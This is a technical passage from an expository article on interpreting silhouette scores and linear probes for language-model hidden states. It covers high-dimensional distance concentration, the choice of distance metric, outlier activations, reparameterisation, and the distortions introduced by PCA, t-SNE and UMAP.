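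For example, suppose 50 of the 4,096 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the other 4,046 have standard deviation 0.1, so the total variance is 50 + 40.5 = 90.5. If the centres are 10 apart along one of the wide coordinates, the effective dimension is 90.5 and the score is about 0.20. If they are 1 apart along one of the narrow coordinates, the effective dimension is about 9,050, more than twice the number of coordinates, and the score is 0.003. In both cases the centres are ten standard deviations apart, and the best classifier makes about 3 errors in 10 million classifications.

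A low score can come from a large number of dimensions, but it can also mean that the embeddings vary little along the label's direction. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) seems to show the opposite case. It tested probes built from the difference between group means, first on the full embeddings and then on only the 64 directions with the most variance. The AUROC changed by less than one percentage point across models and layers, so the useful part of the difference lay mostly in those 64 directions. For a category like that, the round-cloud formula with d in the thousands would probably predict too low a score.

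Unequal variances also change the best classifier. If the coordinates vary independently, it weights each coordinate by the difference in means divided by the variance, so a small but consistent difference can count for more than a large and noisy one. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier that estimates how the coordinates vary together closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and one that uses all the dimensions.

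### When all distances are nearly equal

The small score in the Gaussian example is a case of distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high-dimensional spaces to become nearly equal. Under the definition in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (Powell, 2022), the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from one point to all the others approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

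This happens because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. When the coordinates are independent, the sum grows in proportion to d, but its random variation grows only with √d. In the 4,096-dimensional example, distances within a group average 90.5σ and have a standard deviation of about σ, or roughly 1%. The average distance between groups is only 0.55σ longer. If you pick one pair of points from the same group and another from different groups, the second pair will be closer together about 35% of the time. As d grows, the relative differences between distances shrink toward Rousseeuw's case of equal distances, in which every grouping scores 0.

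*The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) describes a version of this that Hall, Marron and Neeman proved in 2005. As the number of dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed, the points approach a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle in which every pair of points is equally far apart. Data from two classes form two simplices.

Real data may not behave like this. *How high is 'high'?* (2025) calls the limit "rather degenerate" and notes that it conflicts with the common assumption that high-dimensional data lie on a low-dimensional set. Concentration weakens when a few directions account for much of the variance. Its strength depends on a second kind of effective dimension, the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. In the example with 50 wide coordinates, this dimension is about 162, and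 distances within a group vary by between 5% and 6% instead of 1%.

Powell tested whether concentration makes cluster indices useless by computing 24 of them, including the silhouette, Davies–Bouldin, Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn, on simulated data with five Gaussian clusters and between 5 and 350 dimensions. To check whether an index could still identify the right number of clusters, Powell measured how far its value at five clusters stood out from its values at four and six. When the clusters were well separated, 23 of the 24 indices stayed as sensitive or became more so as dimensions were added. The silhouette score became more sensitive, and only the C index became less so.

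This is consistent with the Gaussian example because the two cases add different kinds of dimensions. In the Gaussian example, the gap between the centres is fixed and new dimensions add only noise. Powell drew each cluster's centre at random between −10 and 10 along every coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 inside the clusters, so every new dimension pushed the centres further apart. δ² then grows in proportion to d, so d cancels out of the formula and the score for two typical clusters is about 0.83 in any number of dimensions.

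Powell also replaced half of each cluster's coordinates with uniform noise. The indices did badly in low dimensions and improved as dimensions were added, but the other half of the coordinates still separated the clusters, so the gap kept growing here too. Scattered noise points did much more damage. When they made up 1% of the data, six indices, including Davies–Bouldin but not the silhouette score, still found the right number of clusters more than 80% of the time at every dimension tested. At 10%, every index found it less than about 20% of the time.

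Hidden states could fit either situation. If a label shifts most coordinates by a small amount relative to their spread, the hidden states resemble Powell's clusters with a smaller gap. If it shifts them along one direction, they resemble the Gaussian example, and a wider model would tend to give a lower score than a narrower one, even if a classifier did equally well on both.

### Scores near zero that still track accuracy

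Scores near zero can still rise and fall with a useful quantity, such as the distance between the groups' centres. In the Gaussian example, moving the centres from 10σ to 20σ apart raises the score from 0.006 to 0.024.

In *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024) trained networks on unlabelled photographs with SimSiam, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, three methods that teach a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same photograph. After every 20 passes through the training data, they computed the silhouette score of the true classes in the network's 512-dimensional embeddings and trained a linear probe to predict the classes.

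The silhouette score stayed within 0.05 of zero throughout. Even so, its correlation with probe accuracy during training was high for SimSiam, at 0.93 to 0.97, and was 0.62 to 0.95 for SimCLR. The ranges cover datasets with 10 and 100 classes, with and without the untrained network. For MoCo-v2, the correlation was −0.29 to 0.51, so the score was a poor predictor of probe accuracy.

Dimension is probably not the only reason for the low scores. With 10 or 100 classes, a photograph of a cat is likely to have some other class nearby, which lowers the score because b uses the nearest one. The score and probe accuracy may correlate over training only because both change with time, a problem that comparing finished networks avoids. Among ResNets of different sizes, the score correlated with probe accuracy at 0.95 and 0.97 on the two datasets. When Xu and colleagues pooled three families of networks,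 the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.21. This suggests that the score is safer for comparing similar models than different architectures, whose embeddings may have quite different variances.

Silhouette scores can also be useful for comparing layers. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025) reports scores across the layers of Whisper, a speech recognition model, with recordings labelled by whether the speaker has dysarthria, a speech disorder. The score peaks around layer 13, and classifiers do best between layers 13 and 15.

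Once a probe is close to perfect, the score can show further separation that the probe's accuracy can't. A classifier makes practically no errors whether the groups are 10σ or 20σ apart, but the score is higher at 20σ. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) makes a similar point about image classifiers. After probe accuracy reaches its ceiling, it is the same for all the remaining layers, but a clustering analysis can still find differences between them.

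### Separation is not linear separability

Two groups are linearly separable if some flat boundary has each group entirely on its own side. This doesn't depend on how far the points are from the boundary compared with their spread in other directions. The two clouds in 4,096 dimensions have a silhouette score of only 0.006, but they are almost certain to be linearly separable in any sample of ordinary size.

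Researchers sometimes don't distinguish cluster separation from linear separability. In *HiProbe-VAD*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) detect unusual events in video footage, such as crimes, from the hidden states of a model that processes both video and text. They "assessed the linear separability using the Silhouette score", which peaked around layer 20 on both of their datasets, and took this as strong support for the claim that intermediate layers have better linear separability. The peak shows that the groups were most separated there relative to their spread, but a classifier could do equally well at a layer with a lower score.

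Cai and colleagues' own results show the difference between distances and linear classification. On surveillance videos from the UCF-Crime dataset, their full system reached an AUROC of 86.72% with logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, on the hidden states. When they replaced it with a distance-based classifier, the AUROC fell to 80.34%. On a second dataset, XD-Violence, the same change lowered average precision from 82.15% to 75.65%. The probe evidently used information in the states that the distances didn't reflect well.

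Cai and colleagues also present a "local discriminant ratio" as a measure of linear separability, and it too peaks around layer 20. For each coordinate, they divide the squared difference between the group means by the sum of the two groups' variances, then average over all coordinates. For the round Gaussian clouds, this average is δ²/(2dσ²), the same quantity that determines the silhouette score. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weak confirmation, since both dilute a difference confined to one direction. Treating them as measures of linear separability did little harm to the system, which chose its layer by combining the discriminant ratio with two other statistics and then trained a classifier on that layer.

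*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) tests linear separability with a classifier on held-out data. It notes that the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are, and adds a second measure for cluster separation.

### With enough dimensions, any labels are separable

A linear probe can mislead in the other direction, by separating groups whose labels are arbitrary. A probe on d coordinates has d + 1 numbers to choose, d weights and one threshold. To fit n labelled examples exactly, those numbers have to satisfy n linear equations. If n is no larger than d + 1, a solution exists for any labels, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) states that linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension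 of d + 1, which is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that they can divide in every possible way.

If a researcher records 4,096-dimensional hidden states for 200 prompts and labels each prompt by tossing a coin, a linear probe can almost certainly sort all 200 without error. On new prompts, it will be right about half the time. The silhouette score doesn't have this problem because it has no weights to fit. With two random groups of prompts, a and b have the same average, so the score stays close to zero.

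Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, checked how often such perfect fits occur with real hidden states. They trained a linear classifier on the states from each of 28 layers for each of six two-category datasets, which gave 168 combinations. In 152 of them (90.5%), the classifier made no errors on its training data. The number of combinations that can be perfectly separated may be higher, because some runs stopped before the fitting procedure had converged and may have missed a boundary that exists.

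Perfect training accuracy was a poor guide to how well a probe worked on new examples. The table shows the counts next to the test accuracy of the RAPTOR probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Gao and colleagues measured test accuracy on six models, at the layer that did best on a validation set.

| Dataset | Layers separable on training data (of 28) | Test accuracy across six models |
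|---|---|---|
| Cities | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| Common | 24 | 71.6–74.7% |
| CounterFact | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |

Common was separable in more layers than CounterFact, but its probes did worse on new examples in every model. A paper that reported only training accuracy could have described both categories as perfectly encoded in most layers. Gao and colleagues note that probing studies can have as many dimensions as examples, or more, which is when a probe can separate its training examples perfectly but do poorly on new ones.

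Probe accuracy therefore has to be measured on examples that were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer. Some studies also refit the probe on shuffled labels to see how accurate it is when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses this check on a linear map from hidden states to probabilities.

A classifier's accuracy also depends on where the new examples come from. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. On statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than the true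 ones. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negated statements.

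## How does the choice of distance change the score?

A silhouette score depends on how the researcher measures distance, and the same hidden states can get quite different scores under Euclidean and cosine distance. Papers on hidden states don't always specify which distance they used. Yang and colleagues, who compared grouping by language with grouping by query, define the score for any distance function and give Euclidean distance only as an example. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) specifies cosine distance and notes that the score works with any distance.

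### Euclidean and cosine distance

The Euclidean distance between two hidden states u and v is the length of the difference u − v. Cosine similarity is u·v / (|u||v|), the cosine of the angle between them, and cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. If two groups point in the same direction but one has vectors twice as long, Euclidean distance separates them and cosine distance doesn't.

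When all vectors have length 1, the two distances are closely related:

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

For vectors scaled to unit length, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. The two distances rank pairs of points in the same order, but they can give different silhouette scores because squaring changes the ratios between distances. The halving has no effect on the score. If every Euclidean distance within a group is 0.8 times every distance between groups, the Euclidean score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 and the cosine score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Under Kaufman and Rousseeuw's bands, the first score indicates no structure and the second indicates structure that might be artificial.

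In this simple case, a Euclidean score of s becomes 2s − s² with cosine distance, so scores near zero almost double. The two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions score 0.006 with Euclidean distance and 0.012 with cosine distance measured from the point midway between their centres. The conversion is only approximate when distances within a group vary. A cosine score from one paper can't be compared directly with a Euclidean score from another.

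### Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers can also transform the hidden states before they measure distances. Three transformations are common:

| Transformation | What it does | Effect on distances |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the mean of all the states | Changes cosine distances but not Euclidean ones |
| Standardising | Centres, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | Changes both |
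| Whitening | Centres, then rescales along the directions of variation so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated | Changes both |

Mahalanobis distance, which is Euclidean distance after whitening, works badly for silhouette scores in the full space. Whitening prevents any direction from dominating by giving them all the same variance, including the one along which two group means differ. In 4,096 dimensions, the label can therefore account for at most 1/4,096 of the total variance. For two groups of equal size and spread, this limits the Euclidean silhouette score after whitening to about 0.0002.

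Whitening gives a worse result when there are fewer states than dimensions. A researcher with 200 prompts can whiten only the directions in which those 200 states vary. If the states are linearly independent, as they almost always are, this places them all at exactly the same distance from one another, so the score is 0 for any labels. Estimating the variances on a large separate set of texts avoids both problems, though the large number of dimensions still moves the score toward 0.

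### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

The usual argument for these corrections is that hidden states are anisotropic, meaning that even unrelated texts have states pointing in similar directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found high average cosine similarities in many transformers for text, speech and images. It also cites earlier work in which subtracting the mean made the states of language models almost isotropic. The average similarity between different prompts varies by model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model.

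High cosine similarity does not by itself lower a silhouette score. If the cosine similarity is 0.99 within groups and 0.98 between them, the vectors are nearly parallel, but the cosine distances are 0.01 and 0.02, so the score is 0.5. Adding a large constant to every state shrinks the cosine distances by roughly the same factor, which cancels in the score's ratio of distances. A coordinate that is large and varies between states distorts the score much more.

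Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions. They studied four older models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 coordinates, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|). They averaged each coordinate's contribution over the pairs to find which coordinates produced the similarity. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate produced 99.6% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates produced about 97%.

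They then checked whether these coordinates also determined which pairs were more similar than others. When they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the similarities in the remaining 767 explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities. In the last layer of XLNet the figure was 2.8%. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

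Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether other distances worked better by comparing the models' word similarities with human ratings. Standardising improved the agreement in nearly every layer, except some early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a great deal. The late layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after standardising they did about as well as the middle layers. If silhouette scores fall in the late layers, the cause could also be that the hidden states weren't standardised.

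In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested when the choice of measure matters by comparing nineteen similarity measures on seven datasets and nineteen encoders (models that turn a text into one vector). The encoders included plain language models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine similarity improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055 on the nine crowded encoders, most of them plain language models, but by only 0.001 on the other ten. The best alternatives compared the rank order of the coordinates or added up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so one huge coordinate counted for less.

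The share of variance in the largest coordinate had a correlation of 0.95 with the improvement. The correlation was 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, this raised the average correlation for cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine similarity. Removing ten random directions eliminated 10%. On the other encoders, removing the top directions made cosine similarity slightly worse, which suggests that those directions contained useful information.

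In Parupudi's study, Euclidean distance did about as well as cosine similarity. The evaluation used only the order of the pairs, so the two distances could still give different silhouette scores. The study also suggests checking how much of the variance comes from the largest coordinate before trusting either distance on a language model's hidden states.

### One coordinate can hide a difference or create one

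Suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates. The first is 100 if the prompt ends with a full stop and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Both groups are large, and half the prompts in each end with a full stop.

A harmful prompt is at distance 0 from half of its own group and 100 from the other half, so its mean distance to its own group is a = 50. It is at distance 1 from half of the harmless prompts and just over 100 from the other half, so its mean distance to them is b = 50.5 and its score is 0.01. The score is close to 0 even though the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly, because the full stops create much larger distances within each group.

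Now suppose that every harmful prompt ends with a full stop and no harmless prompt does, perhaps because they come from different datasets. The second coordinate depends on something unrelated to harm and is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half. Then a = 0.5, b = 100 and the score is 0.995, which is close to its maximum even though the model's states don't reflect harm at all.

| What differs between the groups | Score on raw states | Score after standardising |
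|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (small coordinate) | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Full stops (large coordinate) | 0.995 | 0.59 |

Standardising gives both coordinates the same weight, so it reveals the hidden difference in the first case. In the second case, it lowers the score to 0.59, which still looks like good separation. Researchers cannot determine whether a separation comes from harmfulness or from punctuation by any choice of distance.

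### Very large activations in current models

Newer models also have extreme values, though their size depends on the model and the token. One well-known kind is the massive activation. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) gives the original definition, an absolute value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. These values occur in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

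*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. In Llama-3.2-1B, an early MLP produces values of around 400 when one coordinate of its input is large enough, and later layers keep those values in the running sum. The inputs were sequences of random tokens, so the effect doesn't depend on meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the affected state keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers.

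A researcher who records the hidden state at the last token of a fixed chat template may avoid most of this problem, since massive activations tend to occur at other tokens. Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt is riskier. If the first token has a value of 400 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near 0, the average is about 20 for a prompt of 20 tokens and about 4 for a prompt of 100. Two categories of prompts with different typical lengths would then separate along that coordinate. Leaving out the first token removes this particular effect.

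Other large coordinates are harder to avoid. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates in the last layer that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and about 36 in most of their eight models, with 12 in Llama-3-8B and 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In most of the models, these coordinates help to predict common words such as "the". A coordinate's size alone doesn't show whether the model uses it, but setting these coordinates to zero reduced the Llama model's next-word accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%, so deleting them may remove something the model uses.

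Estimates of how much variance is held by coordinates with very large values differ widely. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest coordinate accounts for about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models) and the top five for about 19%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values, one or two directions can hold 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while in other models it takes hundreds of directions to hold that much. The same distance measure can therefore depend on one or two directions in one model and hundreds in another, which makes scores hard to compare between them.

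### Is any distance the model's own?

A rescaling argument suggests that the model itself doesn't rely on any particular distance, so we can't use the model to choose one. Suppose the next layer multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W. We can replace h with Dh, for any invertible matrix D, and W with WD⁻¹. The next layer then computes WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, as before. In the first full-stop example, dividing the large coordinate by 100 and multiplying the weights applied to it by 100 would leave the output unchanged but raise the silhouette score from 0.01 to 0.59.

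Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) made this argument for simple linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* and concluded that cosine similarities can be arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if training constrains every vector to length 1, but ordinary language models don't constrain their hidden states this way.

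In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested the argument on small image classifiers by stretching the states before the final layer and adjusting that layer's weights to compensate. In one test, the stretch was 20 times greater in some directions than in others. Every prediction stayed the same, but about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour. Cain notes that the normalisation layers in transformers might restrict such changes.

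Normalization layers severely restrict which changes of coordinates can be applied to a model's hidden states without changing its output. Most current language models apply RMSNorm before each attention and MLP step, which divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. Take the states (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm now divides the two states by different amounts, and no fixed change to the next weights can compensate for both. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves every length. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) therefore allows any rotation or reflection for models with RMSNorm. Models with LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, allow only rotations and reflections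 that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed.

Rotations and reflections preserve all Euclidean distances and angles, so they leave the silhouette score unchanged. The rescaling argument therefore mostly fails for hidden states taken between layers. Picozzi (2026) still claims, in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, that any invertible linear map can be applied. This is true if the later part of the network may be replaced with anything that computes the same output, for example by adding a step that undoes the map before each normalisation, but not if the network has to remain a standard transformer with different weights.

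Where the researcher records the vectors also matters. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product, so stretching one set and shrinking the other can leave the dot products unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the model's computation therefore doesn't fix the distances and angles among queries or among keys. The original objection applies to a silhouette score for keys, even though it doesn't apply to one for hidden states.

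Standardising has a related weakness, because unlike whitening it depends on the choice of axes. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the hidden states of Llama-2 models to make them easier to store at low precision. The rotation spread the extreme values over all the coordinates without changing the models' output. In the full-stop example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives both coordinates the same variance, so standardising divides both by the same number and the first score stays at 0.01 instead of rising to 0.59. Two versions of a model with identical outputs can therefore have the same raw score but different standardised scores.

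Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the model people actually have. But they say researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs before drawing more general conclusions. Training also favors some equivalent versions of the model over others. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that rotating the weights doesn't change weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but stretching them does.

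### Weighting distance by its effect on the output

Even if a Euclidean distance is well defined, later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. A distance weighted by this effect would have a better claim to be the model's own. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive one for small changes. If δ is a change to a hidden state, its squared length becomes

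δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The matrix J describes how a small change at this layer alters the final hidden state, and H describes how a change in the final hidden state alters the probabilities for the next token. Half of δᵀGδ approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much those probabilities change. A direction that has no effect on any later layer has length zero.

Wang and colleagues used this distance to choose changes that shift a verb's form with little effect on other predictions. For the same shift in verb form, the Euclidean version, which treats all directions alike, disturbed the other predictions more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that Euclidean distance does not accurately measure the effect of a change.

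Computing J exactly for a model with 8 billion parameters takes thousands of derivative calculations for each state. The approximation in *FishBack* takes a few hundred partial runs of the model per case. If a silhouette score needed about as many per prompt, 1,000 prompts would take several hundred thousand partial runs for one layer, whereas Euclidean scores at every layer take only 1,000 ordinary runs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an alternative that whitens the states and then rescales them by their effect on the next layer only.

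G also poses a problem in principle, because it changes from one hidden state to another and is accurate only for small changes. The states for two different prompts can be far apart, and it isn't obvious which G to use between them. Averaging G over many prompts, as Picozzi does for interventions, would give a single matrix and make the score easy to compute, but it would be less accurate for any particular pair.

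Comparing next-token probabilities directly, instead of hidden states, takes less computation because it needs only one run per prompt. Picozzi did this for ten models and found that the similarity rankings of texts matched more closely across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.62 for mid-layer states. But this distance measures separation in the output. At the end of a prompt, it covers only the first token of the response, so two requests could be at distance zero because both answers are about to begin with "I". If H covers only the next token, the weighted distance would also miss a distinction that affects the answer twenty tokens later.

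## What happens to the score after PCA, t-SNE or UMAP?

A projection can change a silhouette score far more than switching from Euclidean to cosine distance does. Two groups of hidden states that score 0.006 in 4,096 dimensions can score 0.89 after projection onto a line. Researchers project hidden states mainly to plot them, but some also compute the score from the projected points.

### PCA as noise removal

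PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The researcher keeps the first few of these directions, called principal components, and discards the rest.

Take the two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions again, with their centres 10σ apart. Along the line through the centres, the variance is 26σ², of which 25σ² comes from the gap between the groups. In every other direction it is σ². Given enough prompts, the first component is therefore almost exactly that line. On it, two points from the same group are about 1.1σ apart on average and two points from different groups about 10σ, which gives a score of 0.89. Every further component adds only noise:

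| Components kept | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 (the full space) | 0.006 |

With few prompts, PCA finds the line less accurately. With 200 prompts, the first component is about 43 degrees from the line, and the score on that component is about 0.84. Adding a second component would lower the score to roughly 0.55, because PCA picks the direction in which this sample happens to vary most.

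Whether the 0.89 is fair to quote depends on the claim. If the claim is that the two groups barely overlap, removing the other directions is reasonable, since a linear probe wouldn't use them either. *The Informativeness of K-Means for Learning Mixture Models* (2017) proves a related result for well-separated round Gaussian groups. With enough data, the best k-means clustering after PCA is close to the true grouping.

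The 0.89 is misleading as evidence that the distinction is a major feature of the hidden states, because it reflects only the first component, which holds 0.6% of the total variance. Researchers who report a score after PCA can prevent this misreading by also giving the share of variance in the retained components.

### When PCA discards the difference

PCA ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels, so it can also remove the direction that separates the groups. In the earlier example with 50 wide coordinates and 4,046 narrow ones, a classifier could be almost perfect when the group centres were 1 apart along a narrow coordinate. The variance along that coordinate is 0.26, compared with 1 for each wide coordinate, so it is the 51st component. A researcher who keeps 50 components retains 55% of the variance but loses the whole difference between the groups. The score falls only from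 0.003 to 0, but the classifier's accuracy falls to chance.

Statisticians have known for decades that PCA can hide groups in data. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) repeats an example that Chang published in 1983, a mixture of two groups in 15 dimensions. A plot of the first two principal components doesn't show the groups. Seeing them requires the first component and the last, which has the least variance.

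The problem gets worse with more groups. *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) describes round groups arranged in pairs, with one pair at opposite ends of each axis. Dropping an axis puts both of its groups in the same place. With ten groups on five axes, a plot of two components could show four groups separately and the other six overlapping in the middle.

In trained networks, a feature's variance can also be a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network in which an easy feature and a harder one play similar roles in the computation. The easy feature accounts for about ten times as much of the variance in the network's internal states, so PCA mostly picks up that one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests, more speculatively, that the most interesting signals in brain recordings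 could also lie in low-variance components. If a category such as deception is a hard feature for a language model, a low score after PCA would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

PCA projects points onto straight lines, so every distance shrinks or stays the same. t-SNE and UMAP instead find which points are neighbours in the full space, then arrange new points in two or three dimensions to keep those neighbours close together.

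t-SNE turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For points i and j it computes

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|²/2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers all points other than i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the perplexity, which the user chooses. It then computes similar probabilities for the points in the plot and moves those points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible. UMAP builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays the graph out by pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked ones apart.

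t-SNE and UMAP are good at keeping neighbours together. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) projected the last-layer hidden states of a language model doing arithmetic to two dimensions and measured trustworthiness, which is high when neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the full space. PCA scored 0.863, t-SNE 0.991 and UMAP 0.995. But a silhouette score depends on the size of distances, and neither t-SNE nor UMAP tries to preserve long ones. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often interpret the distances between clusters in such plots, against the advice of specialists.

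### One plot from strong and weak clusters

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how well separated the groups are in the full space. They add the same constant C to every squared distance between two different points. This multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The neighbour probabilities therefore stay the same, and so do the possible plots.

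Points with these larger distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own new coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points changes the silhouette score but not the t-SNE plots. Suppose all squared distances are 0.04 within groups and 4 between them. The distances are 0.2 and 2, and the score is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 100.04 and 104, so the distances become 10.00 and 10.20 and the score falls to 0.02.

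As C grows, the ratio between any two distances approaches 1 and the score moves continuously towards 0. This leads to the main theorem. Take any dataset and grouping with a silhouette score S, and any number ε above 0 and up to 1. There is another dataset with the score εS and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots, at every perplexity. (The set contains every arrangement at which the algorithm could come to rest, as well as the best one.)

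In a corollary, Bergam and colleagues start with two equal groups, each made up of identical members. The best t-SNE plot puts each group on a single point, so the plot's silhouette score is 1. Adding constants produces datasets with any score between 0 and 1, and the same plot is optimal for all of them. The theorems have counterparts for the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices, so computing those on the plot wouldn't help either.

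Bergam and colleagues tested this on a well-known single-cell dataset with 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions. They built an "impostor" version in which the distances between cells are nearly equal. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are hard to tell apart, but the silhouette score of the impostor data is far lower. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as in the original. Trustworthiness depends only on that order, so it can't distinguish the two datasets either. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both, though in different positions.

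Independent noise can have much the same effect as these constructions, because in thousands of dimensions it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. This is why the two round clouds score only 0.006. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such an amount can be useful, since it filters out noise. When they sampled two Gaussian groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE plots looked much the same. So a clustered plot may correctly show two groups, but it can't show whether the difference between them is large compared with the other variation in the data.

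Nearly equal distances also make the plot unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got very different plots depending on which changes they made.

### Which clusters appear in the plot

*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) summarises earlier theorems which show that, under strict conditions, every well-separated cluster in the data appears as a well-separated cluster in the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study of real datasets that have clear clusters but don't meet these conditions. t-SNE failed to show those clusters even after reasonable tuning.

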